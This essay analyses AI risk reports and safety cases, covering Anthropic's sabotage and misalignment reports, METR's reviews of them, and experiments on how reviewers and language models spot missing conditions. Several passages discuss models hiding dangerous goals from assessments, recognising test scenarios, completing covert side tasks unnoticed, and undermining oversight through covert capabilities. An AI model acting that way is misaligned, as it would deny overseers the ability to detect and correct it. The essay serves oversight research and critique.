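Anthropic's February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 lists eight pathways and no longer includes leaks. It makes four general claims: Anthropic's training is relatively unlikely to produce dangerous goals, an alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals, the model is very unlikely to be able to hide them from the assessment, and the model's limits make ambitious harm very difficult under the existing safeguards.

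The clean assessment is weak evidence unless the model was unable to hide its goals. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR rated its agreement with the claim that the model couldn't hide them as "Uncertain" and found that the evidence for it "does not convincingly add up". METR thought the model might recognise artificial test scenarios. It also objected that the main evidence that the model had limited ability to work independently was a small survey of Anthropic's employees.

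METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It said it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That record was reasonable evidence for a reviewer in March, but it didn't exist when Anthropic decided to release the model.

Anthropic had listed the claims that must stay true for its assessment to cover later models. In its review, METR also wanted the list to include the claim that no other major AI developer uses a Claude model at scale, possibly with weaker safeguards. Without that claim, the argument that the risk of sabotage at other developers is low would be much weaker.

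One of the pilot's premises was already weakening. Anthropic found Opus 4.6 "significantly stronger than prior models" at completing suspicious side tasks unnoticed when told to, and called this concerning. It later told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model was probably less skilled at this than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the skill but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report were also flawed.

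Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) covered a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview. Three days after the report's date, Anthropic clarified that a red team had tested one key component of the monitoring system rather than the whole system. It would be a fallacy of composition to conclude that the system was robust because one part had withstood attack.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of August has the most explicit structure. It divides the risk from misalignment into three parts:

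risk = risk through the eight pathways + risk through other routes + risk from deliberately engineered misalignment

The middle term is the risk from uncovered cases. Anthropic claims that this risk is low, and defends the completeness of its list of pathways under a separate heading, "Claim 7: Threat modeling is sufficient". The defence is thin. It takes up about two pages, compared with nine for Claim 1, and is mostly that Anthropic searched carefully and found these pathways. None of the four headings in the report's limitations section is about the possibility that a pathway is missing.

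Much of the rest of the argument depends on Claim 1, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Covert capabilities are abilities that would let a model undermine the oversight that Anthropic relies on. The fact that nobody has seen severe misalignment is good evidence that there is none if the models have few such abilities, but weak evidence if they have many. Anthropic considers harm from unknown, pervasive misalignment only "somewhat likely to be mitigated", so it needs such misalignment to be very unlikely. Its argument for that also relies on Claim 1.

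Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment "low" in August, up from "very low" in February. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company also disclosed that for eleven months its bioweapon filters had not covered contractors' conversations, and it downgraded its February verdict. The filters were on the list of safeguards but missing where the argument needed them, like the fire suppression system that the Nimrod lacked, so checking that the list was complete would not have revealed the problem.

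A risk report can also leave out a category of risk. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that the report has no chapter or rating for offensive hacking, although hacking accounted for much of what had changed since February. This omission doesn't undermine Anthropic's conclusions about the risks it did rate, but those ratings together aren't enough to show that the models are safe.

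### A true conclusion and an inadequate argument

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the August argument on METR's behalf. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. They thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that METR's own methods would detect a higher risk.

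These judgements are consistent because the level of risk depends on the models and how people use them, while whether a report shows that the risk is low depends on how likely Anthropic would have been to write something different if the risk had been high.

Suppose a reader is 80% confident that the risk is low, and a company would publish a reassuring report 90% of the time when the risk was low. If it would also publish one 70% of the time when the risk was high, reading the report should raise the reader's confidence only to about 84%. If it would do so only 10% of the time when the risk was high, the reader's confidence should rise to about 97%, even though the report could have the same wording and the same true conclusion in both cases.

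The review has limits too. Jurkovic and colleagues call it "relatively lightweight", and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Examples included only in the internal version made the reviewers think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR has also examined Anthropic's claims about automated research, where the danger is that AI speeds up science and engineering more than people can manage. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) judged the catastrophic risk from this to be very low, but METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report,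 agreed that the risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A company can therefore be right that the current risk is low and still miss a sign that it should prepare for greater risk.

Like Google DeepMind's safety case, Anthropic's argument relies on capability limits that its own engineers are working to remove. Those limits are also becoming harder to check. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this judgment partly on past trends and information from Anthropic. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported that capabilities relevant to AI research and development were improving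 rapidly and getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

When a model exceeds the limits, the October conclusion loses its main support, although the risk isn't necessarily high. The conclusion then depends on the safeguards and the alignment evidence, which METR had found inadequate. Unless these improve at least as fast as the models, a reviewer who agreed in October would have no good reason to agree about a much more capable successor.

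Outsiders can check little of this for themselves. METR had extensive access to internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. Cotra (2026) adds in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify.

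### Does arguing for safety bias the writer?

Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, objected to safety cases in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). Because of confirmation bias, people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. She recommended that engineers try to show that the system is unsafe. Haddon-Cave proposed "Risk Cases" for the same reason.

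Ryan Greenblatt applied the objection to AI companies in *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (Redwood Research, 2025). Greenblatt wants companies to publish the evidence for and against serious risk, including incidents, broken commitments and interviews with employees. Such a report wouldn't have to state how high the risk is.

Greenblatt thinks a company that couldn't make a good safety case would very likely carry on anyway, so its researchers would be under pressure to produce one that made the company look good. Greenblatt also doesn't expect companies to write serious safety cases that hold up against the worst risks. People disagree so much about those risks that collecting evidence seems more useful to Greenblatt than defending a verdict.

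Greenblatt also sets out the main counterargument, which is that evidence about AI risk will probably be sparse, and companies can hide it or avoid looking for it. If companies only have to report evidence, a lack of compelling evidence of risk will sound like permission to continue, whereas if they have to prove safety, being unable to do so will sound like a reason to stop. Greenblatt agrees that the burden of proof should be on developers, but expects that in practice they would write bad safety cases and wouldn't stop just because someone pointed this out. One compromise Greenblatt suggests is to include a safety case in the risk report, along with criticism of it.

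A reader replied that changing the name would hardly make authors write more about extreme dangers. Anthropic's documents partly support this, because they are called risk reports but each argues that some risk is low. Bowman also called the pilot a "safety case" in the title of a talk. But Anthropic disclosed the gap in its filters and made its own ratings worse, so it was not suppressing everything unfavourable.

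Defenders of safety cases can also answer Leveson by pointing out that Assurance 2.0 includes a search for defeaters. The search helps most when someone other than the author does it. Whatever Anthropic called its reports, METR did this when it reviewed them.

A report that only collects evidence can't contain the converse error, because it doesn't conclude that the system is safe. But somebody still decides whether to release the model, and if nobody writes down the reasoning from the evidence to that decision, reviewers have no side-claim to challenge. This is a good reason to adopt Greenblatt's compromise and include both the evidence and the reasoning.

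### Can one number be enough?

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The Next Web described the plan in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. The suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

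perplexity = exp(average of −ln p)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to each word that actually came next. Lower perplexity is better. A model that always gives the right word a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words.

To use such a limit as proof of safety, a company would need an inability argument:

If a model is dangerous, its perplexity is below 5. This model's perplexity is above 5. Therefore, it is not dangerous.

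The number 5 is invented, but the argument would need the same first premise with any other number. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic gave reasons to doubt that premise in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which was published with the company's own figures. He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that a limit on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks.

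For example, a company could keep its base model's perplexity at 6 and then train the model for months to complete long projects. The base model's score would stay the same while the finished system became much more capable. Even the finished model's score wouldn't be enough if, as in Vaid's experiment, agents behave differently in teams.

Altman and Brockman proposed the perplexity limit as a trigger for demanding evidence, not as proof that every model within it is safe. A trigger can be useful even if it misses some cases, but regulators or companies may wrongly treat a model that doesn't set it off as approved. A fall in perplexity below the limit can be reason enough to stop and check for adequate safeguards, though a model that stays above the limit may need the same check. Adding other measures, such as performance on long tasks, would catch some of the models that perplexity misses,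 but someone would still have to argue that the measures together cover every dangerous capability.

### Stating when a justification lapses

Under the safety and security chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (2025), a company that signs the code reports to the EU's AI Office on each model that could pose systemic risks. The report must justify why those risks are acceptable and give the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which that justification "would no longer hold". The company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the justification has been "materially undermined".

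Signing the code is voluntary. The EU's AI Act requires the developers of such models to assess and reduce systemic risks whether or not they sign, but the requirement to state these conditions comes from the code.

Anthropic had done something similar in the pilot by specifying which later models the argument covered. Claude Opus 4.1 met the conditions, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not. METR's suggestion about other AI developers would be another good entry, because Anthropic could check from its own sales whether it still holds.

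The condition that matters most for METR's October judgement is harder to use. The statement "This justification lapses when the model becomes capable enough to cause catastrophic harm" is true, but it doesn't help anyone who can't measure that capability. A developer could instead name an observable sign that would appear earlier, such as the model first completing a particular project without help, and commit to reviewing the argument when that happens.

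The code covers only conditions that a developer could reasonably foresee, so it can't ensure that the list is complete. Even an obvious condition helps only if someone checks whether it has been met. Any developer could have written "this justification lapses if the filters are off", but Anthropic's filters missed the contractors' conversations for eleven months.

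## Experiments on people and language models

A company can state the conditions under which its justification lapses only if somebody thinks of them, and METR's reviewers could object only to the gaps they noticed. Psychologists have measured how well people notice that a list of possible failures is incomplete, and computer scientists have begun to test whether language models can help with this.

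### Branches missing from a fault tree

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways something can fail into branches, and each branch into narrower causes. In *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted in 2012), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a tree of reasons a car might not start, with seven main branches: battery charge, starting system, ignition system, fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism, and "all other problems". The participants imagined 100 cases of a car failing to start and estimated how many belonged to each branch.

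Some participants saw the whole tree, while others saw a tree with three branches missing. Every tree included "All other problems", so participants whose tree lacked the ignition branch could count ignition faults there.

| Branches missing from the tree | Share given to "all other problems" | Share it should have received |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8% | – |
| Starting system, ignition, vandalism | 14.0% | 46.8% |
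| Battery, fuel system, other engine problems | 22.7% | 61.1% |

The last column adds the shares that people with the full tree gave to "all other problems" and to the three missing branches. In the second row, people with the full tree gave the missing branches 39 percentage points, but leaving those branches out raised "all other problems" by only about 6. Most of the remaining points went to branches that people could still see. The battery's share, for example, rose from 26% to 43%.

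Experienced mechanics did better than students, but they still raised "all other problems" only about half as much as they should have.

The experiment compares two groups' guesses with each other rather than with repair records, so the full tree's 7.8% could itself be too low. But both groups were estimating the same thing, so they would have given similar answers if the missing branches had made no difference.

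Fischhoff and colleagues also found that a branch seemed more important when it was presented as two branches. A safety case that divides one hazard into many parts may therefore make the other hazards seem less likely, even if its authors only wanted to be thorough.

### Why people underestimate what is missing

One explanation is availability. People judge how common a cause is by how easily it comes to mind, and seeing a branch brings its causes to mind. Another is ambiguity. Someone may think of a faulty starter but count it as a battery problem, in which case they classified the cause differently but didn't overlook it. A third is credibility. People may assume that whoever drew the tree included everything important, and so conclude that little is missing.

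Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested availability, ambiguity and credibility as explanations for the underestimate in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*. They varied how credible the story behind the tree was, and separately observed which causes people could think of and how people sorted those causes. Availability was a broad threat to the accuracy of the estimates, and ambiguity added to the problem where causes or categories were unclear. Credibility explained none of the underestimate, although the participants had definite ideas about what a credible tree should look like.

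*Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* compared people who knew more about the subject with people who knew less. Those who knew more were more accurate and less biased, but they too failed to adjust fully for the missing branches. This agrees with the result for mechanics and is a reason to choose reviewers who know the system well, but not to rely on them to notice everything.

A reviewer who reads a developer's list of hazards and then estimates the probability of a case the list omits does much the same task as these participants. With the first pruned tree, the participants' estimate was less than a third of what it should have been. If a reviewer's estimate of 0.5% were too low by the same factor, the real figure would be about 1.7%. The factor may differ for AI hazards, but the estimate is still likely to be too low.

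If availability is the main cause, reviewers should write down the ways a system could do harm before they read the developer's list, so that the list can't limit what they think of. Many reviewers start with the finished argument and so lose this advantage.

### What happens when somebody names a condition

In *Suppressing valid inferences with conditionals*, Byrne (1989) gave people short arguments. One argument had two premises, that a woman will study late in the library if she has an essay to write and that she has an essay to write. Nearly everyone concluded that she will study late there. Other participants also read "If the library stays open, she will study late in the library", and only 38% drew the conclusion. *Conditionals, Context, and the Suppression Effect* calls this surprising, because people otherwise accept inferences of this form almost unanimously.

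Byrne also tried a sentence that gave another reason to be in the library, and tested for the converse error, which is to infer "she has an essay to write" from "she will study late in the library".

| Extra sentence | Inferred the library from the essay | Inferred the essay from the library |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 71% |
| If the library stays open, she will study late in the library | 38% | 54% |
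| If she has textbooks to read, she will study late in the library | 96% | 13% |

Without an extra sentence, 71% made the converse error. When Byrne mentioned textbooks, only 13% did.

In a safety argument, "If the assistant passes its tests, it is safe to release" is like the rule about the essay, and "the tests must resemble real work" is like the requirement that the library be open. Mentioning the requirement about the tests should make a reviewer less willing to approve a release based on the test results alone.

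The textbooks correspond to another explanation for a good result. Suppose a reviewer accepts that a safe assistant would pass the tests, sees that this one passed, and concludes that it is safe. The reviewer should become more cautious on hearing that an assistant would also pass if it recognised the tests.

Strictly, the people who refused to draw the first conclusion were wrong, since an extra premise never removes a conclusion in ordinary deduction. But they evidently took the second sentence as a reason to doubt the first. Neth and Beller (1999) replicated the effect in *How knowledge interferes with reasoning*. One of their arguments had two premises, that Ann visits the Guggenheim if she is in New York and that she visits it if it is still open. They attribute the effect to people's background knowledge of the world, which participants could also put into formally correct words. A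 reviewer is right to doubt the first sentence, because the developer has to show that its conditions are enough.

These results suggest that naming possible conditions helps people who would otherwise overlook them. But Byrne supplied the extra requirement, so the experiment doesn't show that people can find one for themselves. The example also relied on common knowledge, since everybody knows that libraries close. A reviewer who has never heard that an AI can recognise when it is being tested may not see why "the tests must resemble real work" matters.

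Naming conditions can also do harm. A checklist of ten hazards should help a reviewer consider those ten, but the fault tree experiment suggests that it will make an eleventh seem less likely. Reviewers could reduce this effect by making their own list before using the checklist.

### Software that looks for faults in arguments

*Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues, 2016) proposes software that would translate the claims in a safety argument into logical symbols and search them for known patterns of bad reasoning. If an argument went from "these parts are safe" to "the system is safe", the software would look for a statement about how the parts interact and report a fallacy if it found none. It would also flag an argument that went from "the system is safe under condition 1" to "the system is safe".

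This can find an omission only if someone has already told the software what to look for. The paper also confuses necessary and sufficient conditions in its own section on that mistake, where it says that to mitigate hazards, "the sufficient condition is to identify all the hazards". Identifying them is necessary but not sufficient. The Nimrod's safety case, for example, left some identified hazards open.

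Language models don't need a list of patterns, so they might suggest a condition that nobody had written down. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* describes an early test, in which the model was given 22 questions about eliminative argumentation. Some were about its rules, such as which types of defeater exist, and others asked for made-up examples of a claim and a defeater. Two researchers rated the answers from 1 (totally correct) to 5 (incorrect), and the average was 1.40. The model could therefore use the notation, but the researchers left finding defeaters in a real safety case for later work.

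In 2024, Viger and colleagues used GPT-4, a closely related model, to write 172 defeaters for two industrial cases. One case was for a car's adaptive cruise control, and the other was for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN. One defeater was that the collider's argument relied entirely on one monitoring system to detect dangerous beam losses and assumed that this system would always give a timely warning.

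In *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2025), two people, working with experts on the two systems, rated whether each defeater explained what the flaw was, where it was and why it mattered. They gave 0 for a missing or unacceptable explanation, 1 for a generic one and 2 for a specific and reasonable one. The paper measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The highest kappa for any component was 0.44. In the cruise control case, the raters agreed on 56% of defeaters (42 of 75) when rating the explanation of why the flaw mattered, while chance alone would have given about 57%.

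This is partly because both raters gave mostly 2s, which makes chance agreement high. Even so, if a developer had asked the two raters which doubts were worth pursuing, they would often have given different answers.

Rohlinger and colleagues then trained software on defeaters that the raters mostly agreed on and tested it on ones they disagreed on. They report an average F1 score of 0.84, where 1 would be perfect, but the score appears to count an answer as correct if it matches either rater. For example, when one rater gives a 1 and the other a 2, both answers count as correct.

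For the "what" ratings in the collider case, the simplest program scored 0.86, and none of the more elaborate ones did better. A program that gave every defeater a 2 would have the same precision and recall as the simplest program. The version that Rohlinger and colleagues considered best overall scored between 0.43 and 0.69 when compared with one rater at a time. They report that it agreed with each rater better than the raters agreed with each other, but they had chosen the test defeaters because the raters disagreed about them.

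The method could also be biased against defeaters that point out missing conditions. It measures relevance partly by how similar a defeater's wording is to the wording of the safety case. If the case never mentions a hazard, a defeater about that hazard may look irrelevant. A separate measure of novelty compares defeaters with other defeaters, so it doesn't correct this.

GPT-4 is long out of date, and a current model might write much better defeaters. To find out, researchers would have to check whether the defeaters are true and how many of the real gaps they cover, since a well-written defeater can be wrong and a set of 172 good ones can still omit the most important one.

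*Defeater Cards* covers a later stage, when someone has found a doubt and others need to understand it. It reviews 46 papers and derives 16 criteria for documenting a defeater, such as recording who raised it, what would trigger it and what risk remains after a remedy. The researchers completed cards for a drone and a molecular circuit made from DNA, and published twelve more covering seven systems.

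Filling in a card can reveal an assumption. The drone's safety argument relied on the assumption that combining several sensors makes detection more reliable, because one sensor can compensate for another's errors. In the card's section on reasons, the authors wrote that combining badly calibrated sensors can make shared errors worse. They also noticed that several published defeaters amounted to "Unless it doesn't work", which is harder to write on a form with questions about how and when something would fail. They filled in these cards themselves, though, and leave studies with other users to future work.

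### Confidence Reasoning Graphs

King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, use the structure of a safety case to estimate whether an AI agent has completed a task. The method starts from the claim "the agent succeeded" and has four steps:

1. A language model splits the claim into narrower claims that should be individually necessary and jointly sufficient. It can also restate a general claim in terms of the particular task.
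2. The model goes through the record of what the agent did and attaches evidence to each of the narrowest claims. It marks whether the evidence supports the claim, undermines it or leaves it unverified.
3. A model estimates the probability of each of these claims separately.
4. The method multiplies the probabilities to get an overall estimate.

For example, an agent might have to fix a function that leaves out the last number when it calculates an average. The model might split success into "the reported bug has been resolved" and "no new defects were introduced". It might then restate the first as "the modified loop processes every intended index exactly once". If the agent gave up trying to run the project's tests, the evidence would include the fact that part of the result was unverified.

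Multiplying the probabilities of several likely claims can give a much lower overall probability. In one of the paper's examples, an agent had to enrol an employee in health insurance. The claims about the main task each had a probability of 93% to 96%, but their product was 71%. Including claims about company policy and database integrity lowered the overall estimate to 58%.

King and colleagues tested the method on 2,094 runs by three AI agents. The agents succeeded in 73% of the runs on SWE-bench Verified (fixing software), 39% on EnterpriseOps-Gym (office work with many tools) and 49% on SkillsBench (long tasks that require specialised skills).

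King and colleagues mainly measured calibration error. They sorted the runs by estimated probability into ten groups of about equal size and compared each group's average estimate with its success rate. A group with an average estimate of 90% and a success rate of 60% has an error of 30 percentage points. They also measured how often a successful run got a higher estimate than a failed one, which would be 50% for random guesses.

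The table compares the graphs with simply asking the same model, Qwen-3.8 27B, how likely the agent was to have succeeded.

| Tasks | Calibration error, asking directly | Calibration error, graph | Success ranked above failure, asking directly | Success ranked above failure, graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 18 points | 9 points | 66% | 57% |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym | 49 points | 13 points | 60% | 62% |
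| SkillsBench | 41 points | 11 points | 65% | 65% |

The graphs greatly reduced overconfidence and did best on a score that heavily penalises trusting a failed run. But they were hardly better at distinguishing failed runs from successful ones, and on SWE-bench Verified they were worse. Each estimate cost only 4 to 7 cents.

### Which part of the method helps

In a separate set of 495 runs, King and colleagues removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. When they told the model to reason by splitting the claim but asked for a single estimate, the calibration error was 38 points. When the model built the whole graph, with evidence, and then gave a single estimate, the error was 35 points. It fell to 10 points when the narrowest claims were estimated separately and those estimates were multiplied.

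So writing out the conditions and the evidence barely changed the model's overall judgement. This suggests that a clear diagram may not be enough to make a reader notice what is wrong, although people may respond differently from a language model.

Another comparison kept the graphs and the separate estimates but combined the estimates in different ways. On 192 EnterpriseOps-Gym runs, multiplying gave an error of 13 points, taking the lowest estimate gave 28, and averaging gave 51. Averaging lets high confidence in most conditions make up for low confidence in a necessary one. But averaging ranked a success above a failure 71% of the time, compared with 67% for multiplying. Multiplying therefore reduced the error by lowering estimates that were too high, not by better distinguishing failures from successes.

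A simple correction can also reduce the error. King and colleagues adjusted every method's estimates using runs whose results they knew. On EnterpriseOps-Gym, the error from asking directly fell from 49 points to 16. The graphs still had a lower error, at 7 points, but their lead shrank from 36 points to 9.

Good calibration doesn't show that the list of conditions is complete, because two mistakes can cancel out. Suppose a graph has four claims, each with a probability of 95%. Multiplying these probabilities gives an estimate of 81%. If the four claims always fail together, the probability that all of them hold is 95%, so the estimate is too low. Suppose the graph also omits a fifth condition, which holds in 86% of the cases where the other four do. The agent then succeeds about 82% of the time, so the estimate is nearly right even though a condition is missing.

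### Are the splits necessary and sufficient?

In appendix A.11, King and colleagues checked whether the graphs met their own requirement. Three language models judged 300 graphs, half built by Qwen-3.8 27B and half by GPT-5.6 Sol. They judged sufficiency by deciding whether the narrower claims together imply the claim above them, and necessity by deciding whether the claim above implies each narrower one. The ranges below cover the three judges.

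| Model that built the graphs | Splits judged sufficient, SWE-bench Verified | Splits judged sufficient, SkillsBench | Claims judged necessary, EnterpriseOps-Gym | Calibration error on the three sets of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92–99% | 85–92% | 65–80% | 16 to 24 points |
| Qwen-3.8 27B | 67–82% | 68–79% | 42–64% | 9 to 13 points |

The models were better at producing sufficient claims than at leaving out unnecessary ones. For a safety argument, this is the less dangerous weakness, because an unnecessary condition only wastes effort. The models did worse at restating claims. The new version had the same meaning as the old one only 14% to 75% of the time, depending on the judge, the model and the tasks. A condition can disappear at this step too. In the averages example, the loop could process every number once and the function could still divide by the wrong total.

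GPT-5.6 Sol's graphs met the requirement better but gave worse estimates. On EnterpriseOps-Gym, its estimates averaged 15%, but the agents succeeded 39% of the time. King and colleagues reasonably conclude that a graph doesn't have to be perfect to give useful estimates. But a company couldn't cite a well-calibrated estimate as evidence that its conditions are sufficient.

The sufficiency scores also come from an easier task than writing a safety case. King and colleagues wrote the first set of conditions themselves, and the models only had to divide those conditions further. For software tasks, the first set said that an agent succeeds "if and only if" it implements every requirement and introduces no regressions, meaning that it breaks nothing that worked before. The writer of a safety case has to find the first set too, without an agreed definition of "safe" to copy it from.

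Like human reviewers, the judges can notice that a split is insufficient only if they identify a case that the narrower claims don't cover. Two of the three judges were also the models that had built the graphs. If all three models overlooked a condition, its absence would not be counted as a gap. As an independent check, researchers could examine runs in which the agent failed and see whether any claim in the graph was false. If every claim was true, the split must have missed something. The benchmarks record which runs failed, so this check wouldn't rely on a model to identify the missing case.

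### How to test reviewers of AI safety cases

None of these experiments tested whether structured arguments help reviewers find a condition that an AI developer has left out of a real safety case. The fault tree participants estimated proportions, Byrne's participants judged short arguments, and the graph experiments used tasks whose results a program could check.

A trial could take an AI safety case with known gaps and give its content to groups of reviewers in different forms: ordinary prose, a diagram, or a diagram that states each side-claim. A fourth group could get the prose and a list of possible missing conditions that omits some of the known gaps. Comparing this group with the prose group would show whether the list helps reviewers find the gaps it names but makes them worse at finding the others, as the fault tree experiment suggests it might. The researchers should also count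 false alarms, because a reviewer who objects to everything will find every gap.

If 30% of reviewers notice a particular gap in prose and 50% notice it in a diagram with side-claims, the trial would need about 90 reviewers in each of those two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The review of Google DeepMind's case took roughly four person-months, which is too much work to repeat on that scale. Researchers could instead use short extracts with several gaps each, which a reviewer could read in an afternoon, but they would learn less about gaps that reviewers can notice only after studying the whole system.
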